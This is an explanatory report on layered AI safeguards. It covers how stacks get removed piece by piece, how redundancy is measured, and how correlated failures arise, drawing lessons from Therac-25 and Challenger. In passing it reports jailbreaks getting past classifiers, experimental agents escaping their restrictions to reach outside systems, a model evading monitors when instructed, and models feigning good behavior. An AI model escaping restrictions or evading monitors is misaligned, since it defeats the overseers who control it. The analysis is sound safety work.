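# How layered AI safeguards get removed one at a time as each looks redundant

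## What the layers are and how one gets removed

Companies that build advanced AI systems protect them with several safeguards at once because none works every time. A developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, limits what each account can do, has staff review suspicious cases, monitors the system in use, and releases new models to small groups before the general public. Each safeguard is called a layer, and the layers protecting one system make up its stack. Defense in depth is the practice of relying on several different layers so that no single failure leads to harm.

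Any one layer of a stack may look unnecessary while the others work, and every layer has drawbacks that somebody would like to avoid. A developer can therefore dismantle its stack through a series of decisions, each made for good reasons. The problem is older than AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from the nuclear and chemical industries.

### Origins in nuclear and chemical safety

*Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates the introduction of defense in depth in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. Engineers started with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel itself, its cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment. Because barriers can fail, designers put further levels of protection around them. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*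 (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists five levels, with the next taking over if one fails: sound design that prevents faults, controls that detect and correct abnormal operation, safety systems that keep an accident in check, measures that stop a severe accident from getting worse, and emergency response outside the plant.

The advisers wanted the levels to be independent, so that a failure at one would not disable the next. They wrote that having several elements of defense does not justify running a plant without one of them, and that all of them should normally be available while a reactor is at power. A supplement, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), called for stronger independence between levels and warned of common cause failures, in which a single event disables several protections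 at once. The corresponding worry for AI safeguards is correlated failure, in which two or more layers tend to miss the same cases.

During the 1990s, chemical companies turned the idea into a calculation called layer of protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes as a simplified tool using order-of-magnitude estimates. According to AIChE, an analyst picks an accident scenario, estimates how often the triggering event occurs, and combines that frequency with the probability that each layer fails when needed. If the resulting accident frequency is too high, the plant needs another layer. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* requires any safeguard that counts in the calculation to be able to stop the scenario regardless of the triggering event or what the other layers do. The operator must also keep it validated, maintained and audited,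 with a formal process for managing changes.

Miss rate and residual risk also apply to AI. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop, and residual risk is the risk that remains after every layer has acted.

The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argued that disasters in well-protected systems need several failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient. Many of these failures are latent, meaning that managers or designers introduce them long before the accident and they lie dormant until some local event exposes them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the best-known picture of layered defense, comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, and harm follows when the holes in many slices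 briefly line up.

The Swiss cheese model fits AI misuse imperfectly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. People who attack an AI system look for holes in its safeguards, and they can try again after each failure.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the basic case for layering AI safety techniques. Suppose a single technique fails one time in a hundred. Ten much worse techniques, each failing one time in ten, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is no better than using one of them alone. The protection layers give therefore depends on how much their failures overlap, which is harder to measure than the failure rate of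 any one layer.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Leading developers now describe their own protections in these terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that no single safety mechanism on Claude Fable 5, which was released that June, is a perfect defense, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, calls refusal "only one layer of our safety stack." Dung and Mai find the same framework in Google DeepMind's published approach to misuse.

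Suppose a user asks such a model for working code to break into a hospital's network. The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline requests that its policies forbid. This layer works on the current conversation, and its main drawback is over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. OpenAI's biology tests show the trade-off. Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to severe requests, up from 0.943 for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

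Refusal training tends to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On a set of adversarial prompts asking for severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%. The comparison puts Sol, the older model, at a disadvantage because OpenAI had its attacking programs write the prompts to defeat earlier models, and the prompts are nothing like ordinary traffic. But the same model's refusal training did well on one set of severe requests and very badly on another, so a miss rate means little without a description of who is asking. The model may also miss a harmful project when a user splits it into innocent-looking steps across several sessions or accounts.

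If the model starts to comply with the hospital request, classifiers may still stop it. These are separate automated systems that check the user's input, the model's output or both. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of forbidden kinds of help and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor patterns in the model's internal activity and pause the answer while another check runs.

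Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that lets fewer dangerous requests through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and acknowledges that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. Jailbreaks work on classifiers too. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic judged the finding minor because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

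An attacker who fails once will probably rephrase and try again. Rate limits and account checks help defend against this. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period. Account checks use the account's history and what the developer knows about its owner. Fifty variations on the hospital request form a pattern even if each one looks borderline on its own. OpenAI can respond to such a pattern by adding monitoring, refusing more requests, restricting access to advanced capabilities, or banning the account. It calls enforcement against whole accounts coarse, because security professionals doing legitimate work can trigger it. These checks are weakest against patient attackers who spread their work over many accounts, and against anyone who takes over a trusted user's account.

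Human reviewers check some flagged accounts and can weigh context that software handles badly. Breaking into a network can be a crime or a paid security test, and Anthropic notes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. People are slow and expensive, so OpenAI reserves manual review for certain cases that its automated systems have escalated. Reviewers don't see attacks that those systems fail to flag. They may also approve an attack they do see, because people who must approve a long run of mostly harmless actions pay less attention as they go, which is called approval fatigue.

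Monitoring checks for harm while the system operates and afterwards, including harm that no user asked for. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor for customers' use that reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when the model appears to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as an additional layer of protection that comes "with significant compute cost." Because the monitor runs alongside the model's work, harm can occur before it intervenes. With some ways of connecting to the model, the monitor cannot pause a conversation. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

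Staged rollout surrounds all of these layers by limiting who can send a request. Anthropic first gave a model of this class to a handful of organizations, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version with added safeguards followed less than three months later. OpenAI is opening Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions in phases. Early users can expose a weakness while few people can exploit it. However, everyone else has to wait, and a small, vetted group is unlikely to try everything the public will.

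Developers can design these layers to be independent. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers and after-the-fact checks, "to decorrelate our safeguards." This should help, but the layers may still miss the same attacks.

### Five forms of removal

A developer rarely announces that it is removing a safeguard, and much of what weakens a stack does not look like removal to the people involved. Reason observed that many accidents in complex systems begin when operators disable defenses, deliberately or unwittingly, to pursue goals that seem sensible at the time. This report therefore counts any loss of a layer as removal, which takes five forms.

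- Deletion: the developer ends a layer and puts nothing in its place, as when a company stops reviewing flagged accounts.
- Narrowing: the layer stays but covers less. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote the classifier's rules to let benign uses through.
- Replacement: a different safeguard takes over the job, as when an AI model does the checking that people used to do. The substitute may be better or worse, and it may share weaknesses with the layers around it.
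- Suspension: someone switches the layer off for a particular purpose or period. At Chernobyl, Reason recounts, the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. In July 2026, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions during internal cybersecurity research and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, which implies that they were not fully in force during the research.
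- Lapse in practice: the rule stands, but people stop carrying it out, whether once or as a habit. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because an overworked crew, under pressure to keep to the schedule, overlooked them. Where everyday practice separates slowly from written procedure, Scott Snook's term is practical drift.

None of these forms of removal is necessarily a mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, and it always meant to refine the rules. Narrowing a safeguard that blocks legitimate research can be the right decision, but that depends partly on the other safeguards, which the people making the decision may not have examined.

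### A stack of four layers

For example, an AI system might face 10,000 harmful attempts a year and have four layers of safeguards. Each layer has a miss rate, the share of harmful attempts reaching it that it fails to stop: 0.1 for refusal training, 0.1 for the classifier, 0.5 for rate limits, and 0.2 for human review. The example leaves out monitoring and staged rollout to keep the arithmetic short.

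These round numbers are hypothetical but plausible. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak test, a miss rate of about 0.09. Combined safeguards also let some requests through. When SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal.

In the example, ten harmful attempts a year succeed with all four layers in place, assuming the layers fail independently. Suppose one team lifts the rate limits because they frustrate paying customers. The next year, another team ends human review because reviewers seldom find anything the classifier hasn't already blocked. Later, a product group drops the classifier because it raises false alarms and the model refuses most harmful requests on its own. Each removal has a definite benefit, and each time the remaining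 layers seem sufficient. A period without incidents can also change what people regard as safe, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance.

The company now depends on refusal training alone, an arrangement nobody would have approved at launch. It got there by removing its other safeguards one at a time, and each removal seemed reasonable to the people who made it.

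## Why each layer measures as nearly worthless while the others stand

The company in the example gave up three of its four safeguards. Before it gave up the first, a careful analyst could have shown that any one of the three was preventing very little harm. A layer makes a difference only to attempts that every other layer would miss, and few attempts meet that condition while the other layers work.

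### The leave-one-out test

When layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. For the four layers in the example:

residual risk = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

One attempt in a thousand succeeds, or 10 of the 10,000 that the system faces each year.

The natural way to value a layer is the leave-one-out test, which compares the risk of the full stack with the risk when only that layer is missing. Without rate limits, the product is 0.002 and 20 attempts succeed, so the rate limits prevent 10 a year. Removing only human review adds 40 successful attempts, and removing only the classifier adds 90, which brings the sum for the three layers to 140. But a company that removes all three has only refusal training, which misses one attempt in ten, so 1,000 attempts succeed. That is 990 more than with the full stack, about seven times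 the sum of the separate results.

The gap arises because most attempts that one layer would stop are attempts that another layer would stop anyway. On its own, the classifier would block 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts. The other three layers already stop all but 100, so the classifier decides the outcome of only those 100, and it blocks 90 of them. In general:

harm a layer prevents = attempts × (1 − its miss rate) × the product of the other layers' miss rates

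The last factor depends only on the layers that aren't being tested. If better training cut the refusal layer's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the classifier's measured value would fall from 90 to 9, even though the classifier had not changed. Improving one safeguard therefore makes the others look dispensable.

Experiments on real safeguards show that this masking can be complete. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to attack. One attack appended the same precomputed string of characters to every harmful request and succeeded 32% of the time against the unprotected model. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text cut that rate to zero, as did a guard model, which classifies prompts and responses. In a stack of these two, a leave-one-out test on this attack would have shown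 no benefit from either, and a developer who removed both because of those results would have returned the attack's success rate to 32%.

Small contributions are also hard to detect. Suppose the company tries 1,000 harmful attempts on the full stack and another 1,000 on the stack without rate limits. It should expect one attempt to succeed in the first test and two in the second. By chance alone, the weaker stack will do at least as well as the full one in about 39% of comparisons. A team that wanted to drop the rate limits could easily take that result as evidence that the limits do nothing.

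### Removing layers in sequence

The leave-one-out test correctly measures the effect of removing one layer, but only while all the others stay. Once a layer has been removed, the earlier results are no longer a reliable basis for removing a second, because each layer was tested with all the others in place.

Suppose the company measures again before each decision. Dropping the rate limits raises the number of successful attempts from 10 to 20, an increase of 10. Human review now matters more, because more attempts depend on it. Dropping it raises the total from 20 to 100, an increase of 80, compared with 40 in the original test. Dropping the classifier last raises the total from 100 to 1,000, an increase of 900, which is ten times the increase in the original test.

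The order of removal greatly affects the increase measured for each layer, but not the total. If the classifier had gone first and the rate limits last, removing the classifier would have added 90 successful attempts a year, human review 400 and the rate limits 500. Removing the rate limits first adds only 10. Removing any layer adds the fewest successful attempts when all the others are still in place.

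This arithmetic makes it hard to claim that sensible decisions alone can dismantle a stack. A developer who re-measured after each removal would see the danger grow, and a company willing to accept 10 more successful attempts a year would probably refuse 900. The simplest explanation for continued removal is that people reuse old measurements. A manager who relies on the results from launch will see increases of 10, 40 and 90, approve all three removals and expect 140 more successful attempts. Developers may also skip re-measurement because a quiet year makes it seem unnecessary, or because another team decided on the previous removal. Even fresh tests show only the latest increase, unless somebody has set a limit on the total.

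### Differences and ratios

Nuclear engineers have a measure, called risk achievement worth, that avoids part of this problem. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguished a safety feature's value in reducing risk further from its value in keeping risk at the present level. Risk achievement worth measures the second. The paper *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* defines it as the risk when a component has failed divided by the risk in the base case, and describes it as one of the most widely used measures of importance.

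In the example, risk achievement worth is 20/10 = 2 for the rate limits, 50/10 = 5 for human review and 100/10 = 10 for the classifier. When layers fail independently, this ratio is one divided by the layer's miss rate, so it doesn't change when other layers are improved or removed. The ratios can also be multiplied to show that removing all three layers raises risk by a factor of 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. A manager who had kept the ratios from launch and multiplied them would have correctly predicted 1,000 successful attempts a year.

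The first of the two questions that Vesely and colleagues separated is less useful here. If an attempt must get past every layer, perfecting any one layer would eliminate the risk, so a measure of possible improvement ranks all four equally.

Ratios also have a weakness, because they don't show scale. Risk doubles when successful attempts rise from 10 to 20 and when they rise from 500 to 1,000, but the second change does fifty times as much harm. A safeguard against a trivial hazard can therefore have a large ratio. A developer needs the difference to know how much harm removing a safeguard would do today, and the ratio to know how much the removal would multiply the effect of later changes to the stack.

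The ratio also does not help someone who only looks at layers one at a time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the US nuclear regulator, noted that engineers typically calculate these measures for individual components, although some decisions affect whole groups. A group can be significant for risk even when none of its members is. The committee was also uneasy about cut-offs. In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its risk achievement worth exceeded 2 and a second measure exceeded its own threshold. Other applications used different numbers, and nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of reactor accidents.

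### Dividing the credit

If removing three layers causes 990 units of harm and the separate tests account for only 140, the remaining 850 come from losing several layers together and belong to no single layer. Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among contributors, assign all 990 units to individual layers. For each layer, the method averages the harm its removal adds across every order in which the layers could be removed.

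If refusal training stays in place, the other three layers can be removed in six orders. Removing the rate limits adds 10 in the two orders where they go first, 50 in the one where only human review has gone before, 100 in the one where only the classifier has, and 500 in the two where they go last. The average over the six orders is 195. The same calculation gives 360 for human review and 435 for the classifier, and the three averages sum to 990.

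| Layer | Miss rate | Added harm, removed alone | Added harm, removed in sequence | Risk achievement worth | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 195 |
| Human review | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 5 | 360 |
| Classifier | 0.1 | 90 | 900 | 10 | 435 |
| All three | | 140 (sum) | 990 (sum) | 100 (product) | 990 (sum) |

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ most when two components do the same job. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), a paper on explaining the predictions of language models, considers a case where two parts of a model play the same critical role and only one is needed. Leave-one-out gives each part a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a version of this by giving every agent in a team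 of AI agents an identical clone. Leave-one-out scores collapse because a missing agent's clone can still do the work.

A Shapley value is still the wrong number for deciding whether to drop the rate limits now. With the other layers in place, dropping them would add 10 successful attempts, not 195. The method is better suited to deciding which layers deserve budget and maintenance, since it does not treat a safeguard as worthless just because another one is working. It also takes many measurements, because it requires testing every combination of layers, which means 16 combinations for four layers and 1,024 for ten.

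### Layers that miss the same attempts

All of this assumes that layers fail independently. They often do not, partly because some attempts are harder than others for almost any safeguard to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a model of this effect by the reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Even if two safeguards are unconnected, they will fail together more often than the product of their miss rates predicts when the same cases are difficult for both.

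Suppose 2,000 of the year's 10,000 attempts are subtle and 8,000 are crude. Refusal training and the classifier each miss 40% of the subtle attempts and 2.5% of the crude ones, so each still has an overall miss rate of 0.1. Within each group the two layers fail independently, so together they miss 320 subtle attempts and 5 crude ones, or 325 in total. Multiplying their overall miss rates would have given 100.

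Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that see the same input. If their miss rates are p and q, and r is the correlation between their failures, then:

joint miss rate = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

When r is zero, this reduces to the product. In the example of subtle and crude attempts, r is 0.25, which more than triples the joint miss rate. The correlation can also be negative. Ghanem notes that Littlewood and Miller, who extended the original model, showed that deliberately using different methods can in principle make the joint miss rate lower than it would be if the layers failed independently.

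Correlation between the classifier and refusal training weakens the stack and reduces what the classifier adds to it. If rate limits and human review still fail independently, 32.5 attempts a year now get through all four layers, instead of the 10 given by the product formula. Removing the classifier now adds 67.5 successful attempts instead of 90, because refusal training also blocks more of what the classifier would have blocked. As the overlap grows, more attempts get through the full stack, and removing the classifier adds fewer. When the two layers miss exactly the same attempts, 100 succeed each year with or without the classifier, so the classifier is redundant. Refusal training is then equally redundant as long as the classifier stays, but removing both would let 1,000 attempts through.

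### How often separate safeguards fail together

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on one million random test cases.

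Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126, as calculated from the study's test statistic. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when numerical precision is limited. The shared failures occurred across both universities, so similar teaching at one of them does not explain the result.

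Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, so they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it fails. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both parts of that conclusion. They gave the same specification to agents built on models from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs had made the same error in a geometry problem about circles. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the theory predicted.

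Evidence about AI safety techniques relies less on measurement and more on argument. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of aligning AI systems against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods are easy for developers to adopt: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail in the same five conditions, which include a model that learns early in development to feign good behavior and tasks that are about as hard to check as to carry out. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process the three methods share. The two methods they rate as having the fewest failure modes would sacrifice far more performance or require far more human labor. If that pattern holds more widely, the layers that add the most independent protection will often be the ones a company has most reason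 to cut. However, the ratings are judgments about future systems, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory.

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grew more alike as capability rose, in a study of 130 models that compared each model only with those from other developers and adjusted for the agreement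 expected by chance.

These results are indirect evidence about safety stacks, since a general-knowledge quiz does not resemble an attack. Both studies also used models from early 2025 or before. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is more directly relevant. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 should be blocked. Several safeguards then judged each action. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were AI models asked for a verdict.

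The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the AI judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent misses. By Yang's stricter count, which treats a referral to a human as a miss, any two judges gave as much protection as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and one judge gave as much as about two. Taking the second judge from a different company made little difference.

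Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges among 560 cases, but this does not prove that they are independent. The data also leave it unclear why the judges fail together, since shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on the method of calculation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that difficulty played a large role. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, but two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620. Adjusting for how readily the model complied with each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

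### Overlap on familiar attacks

Some layers are redundant, and a developer can find them. Yang added a package of cloud computing rules to the fixed rules, which cut the share of dangerous actions they missed from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. The package added nothing to a stack that already had three AI judges, because it caught no action that they had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had let through. A layer's accuracy in isolation is therefore a poor guide to its value, as is its leave-one-out score. Goel and colleagues cite a similar case in training. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two behave much alike.

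A finding that a safeguard is redundant applies only to the attacks tested. The text filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment blocked every prompt carrying the fixed string and none of 100 prompts that an attacking program composed from fluent sentences. If it had been tested only on the fluent prompts, it would have seemed useless. The guard model cut the success rate of those fluent attacks from 74% to 3%, which could have persuaded a developer that the other six safeguards were unnecessary. But when an AI model attacked by repeatedly rewriting its own prompts, 19% of the attacks succeeded despite the guard, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

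Yang saw a comparable change without any attacker adapting to the safeguards. The fixed rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that their developers had used, one to tune the rules and the other to patch gaps in them. In a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target, they missed 53%. Two layers that catch the same familiar cases may differ on new ones, so that the layer that looked redundant is the only one that works. They may also share a weakness that the familiar cases never exposed.

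More testing helps only up to a point. Drawing on NASA's work on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because joint failures are too rare to observe. A developer guarding against ordinary misuse can collect enough failures to estimate how often layers fail together. But the evidence that a layer is redundant will be weakest for catastrophes that must essentially never happen, where a mistake would do the most harm.

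A layer's miss rate can also depend on whether another layer exists. One of Yang's judges often answered that a human should review the action. The judge was the most accurate in the study if those referrals count as stopping the action, missing 1.4% of dangerous actions, but it missed 9.8% if no human is there to receive them. A company that ended human review would therefore make this judge seven times as likely to let a dangerous action through, and a leave-one-out test that kept the judge's old miss rate would not show that increase.

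## How a period without incidents is taken as proof

Suppose the company in the example has ended human review and kept its other three layers. A year passes without serious harm, and somebody cites that record to propose dropping another layer. Engineers and managers in several industries have reasoned this way. But a clean record is usually weak evidence of safety, because serious incidents are rare whether or not the missing layer was needed.

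### What a clean year shows

Ending human review raised the number of successful harmful attempts from 10 to 50 a year. Most successful attempts cause no harm, since the code may not run or the user may lose interest. If one in a hundred causes serious harm, the company should expect 0.1 serious incidents a year with human review and 0.5 without it.

When incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. Here, that chance is 90% with human review and 61% without it. If ten companies removed human review, about six would finish the first year with a clean record, even though serious harm had become five times as frequent at all ten.

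A manager might start out thinking it equally likely that human review was useless, which would leave the rate at 0.1 incidents a year, or that it was needed, which would put the rate at 0.5. A year without incidents is about 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so it should raise her confidence that review was useless from 50% to 60%. She would need more than seven such years in a row to reach 95%.

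A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean record still leaves plausible. The chance of n clean years in a row is e^(−rate × n). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for the rate gives:

95% upper bound = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n incidents a year

After one clean year, the company can rule out only rates above about three serious incidents a year, six times its actual rate of 0.5. It would need six clean years to rule out rates above 0.5 and thirty to rule out rates above 0.1. The same calculation applies to tests. If 300 harmful attempts all fail, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

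Even these figures hold only if the rate stays the same. AI developers replace their models often, and attackers learn, so a year without incidents on last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's.

The incident record is most misleading early in a series of removals. If the company drops the rate limits first, then human review, then the classifier, the expected number of serious incidents a year rises from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 1, then to 10. If it waits a year after each of the first two removals, it has a 30% chance of seeing no serious incidents in those two years. It would then drop the classifier and should expect ten serious incidents in the third year.

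Counting successful attempts would work better than counting disasters, because 10 a year is easy to tell from 50. But the company can count only the attempts it notices, and human review was one of the ways it noticed them. Ending review can therefore reduce the number of known incidents while the true number rises.

### Layers that seldom act

Human review comes last in the example, so reviewers see only what the other layers missed. About 50 harmful attempts a year reach them, and they stop 40. If one in a hundred successful attempts causes a serious incident, the reviewers prevent about one serious incident every two and a half years, but nobody can tell which of the blocked attempts would have caused it.

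If better refusal training cut that layer's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, only five harmful attempts a year would reach the reviewers, who might go for months without finding a real one. They would find equally little if they had stopped paying attention and were approving everything. A layer that never stops anything may be unnecessary, broken, or a working back-up that has not yet had anything to stop. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of how many harmful attempts reached the layer, as well as a count of those it stopped.

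A back-up can also act often without anyone recognizing what it is doing. This happened with the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine. People discovered it only after the manufacturer had built a successor with fewer back-ups.

### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive radiation overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

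The Therac-25 treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, with a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. These parts sat on a turntable, and if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this, and the computer only added convenience. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it gave the software more responsibility for safety and left out some of the hardware protections.

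Leveson and Turner had little information about AECL's internal decisions, but they note that companies were increasingly dropping hardware interlocks because they thought them not worth the expense or trusted software more. AECL had some reason for confidence because it had adapted its software from earlier machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing and use had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

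The software had a fault that depended on timing. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program did not register a correction made during that time. This left the machine with some settings for X-rays and others for electrons. The patient, who was due 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

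The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL assumed that it was safe because it was reliable. By the rule of three, 30,000 treatments without an overdose would still be compatible with a rate of one overdose in every 10,000. The risk also rose over time, because the fault appeared only when operators edited quickly, and they became faster with practice.

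The Therac-20 had the same software fault. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center at the University of Chicago, investigated why the center's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He found that certain sequences of edits triggered the fault, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The interlocks had been preventing a dangerous error ever since the center acquired the machine, but everyone had treated the blown fuses and tripped breakers as a nuisance.

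The Therac-20's injury record made its software look safe, but that software ran with the interlocks in place. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. Similarly, an AI model's good record behind classifiers and human reviewers does not show how it would perform without them.

AECL also told customers, and may have believed, that its record was cleaner than it was. In February 1986 it assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the Therac-25 could not have burned a patient there, partly because there had apparently been no similar cases. Seven months earlier, the machine had badly injured a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL never established the cause of that accident, but it improved a switch and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later gave that claim as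 a reason for not suspecting the machine.

After the Hamilton accident, a consultant, a Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer all asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL did not agree to add one until 1987, after a different software fault had led to a sixth overdose. In the meantime, a clinic in Vancouver had fitted its own interlock. AECL called it redundant, but other users of the machine disagreed. AECL's final repairs included the turntable device and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse.

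### Challenger

Nobody at AECL seems to have known that the Therac-20's interlocks were hiding a fault. People at NASA knew about the damage to the space shuttle's boosters. They measured it and discussed it before launches, but still concluded that it was safe to fly.

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The joints of its solid rocket boosters used rubber-like O-rings to hold in hot gas, with a secondary O-ring behind each primary one as a backup. Gas first eroded a primary O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Most flights in the next two years showed no erosion, but it was common from early 1984. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found that gas had blown past primary O-rings.

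The damage on Mission 51-B, that April, was worse. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014) describes erosion of a secondary O-ring, which meant the primary had failed and the joint had depended on its back-up. Investigators blamed the leak-check procedure. NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal flag for a serious safety issue, on later flights, but the booster project's manager waived it before each one.

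Space shuttles had flown 24 missions without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one in eight flights.

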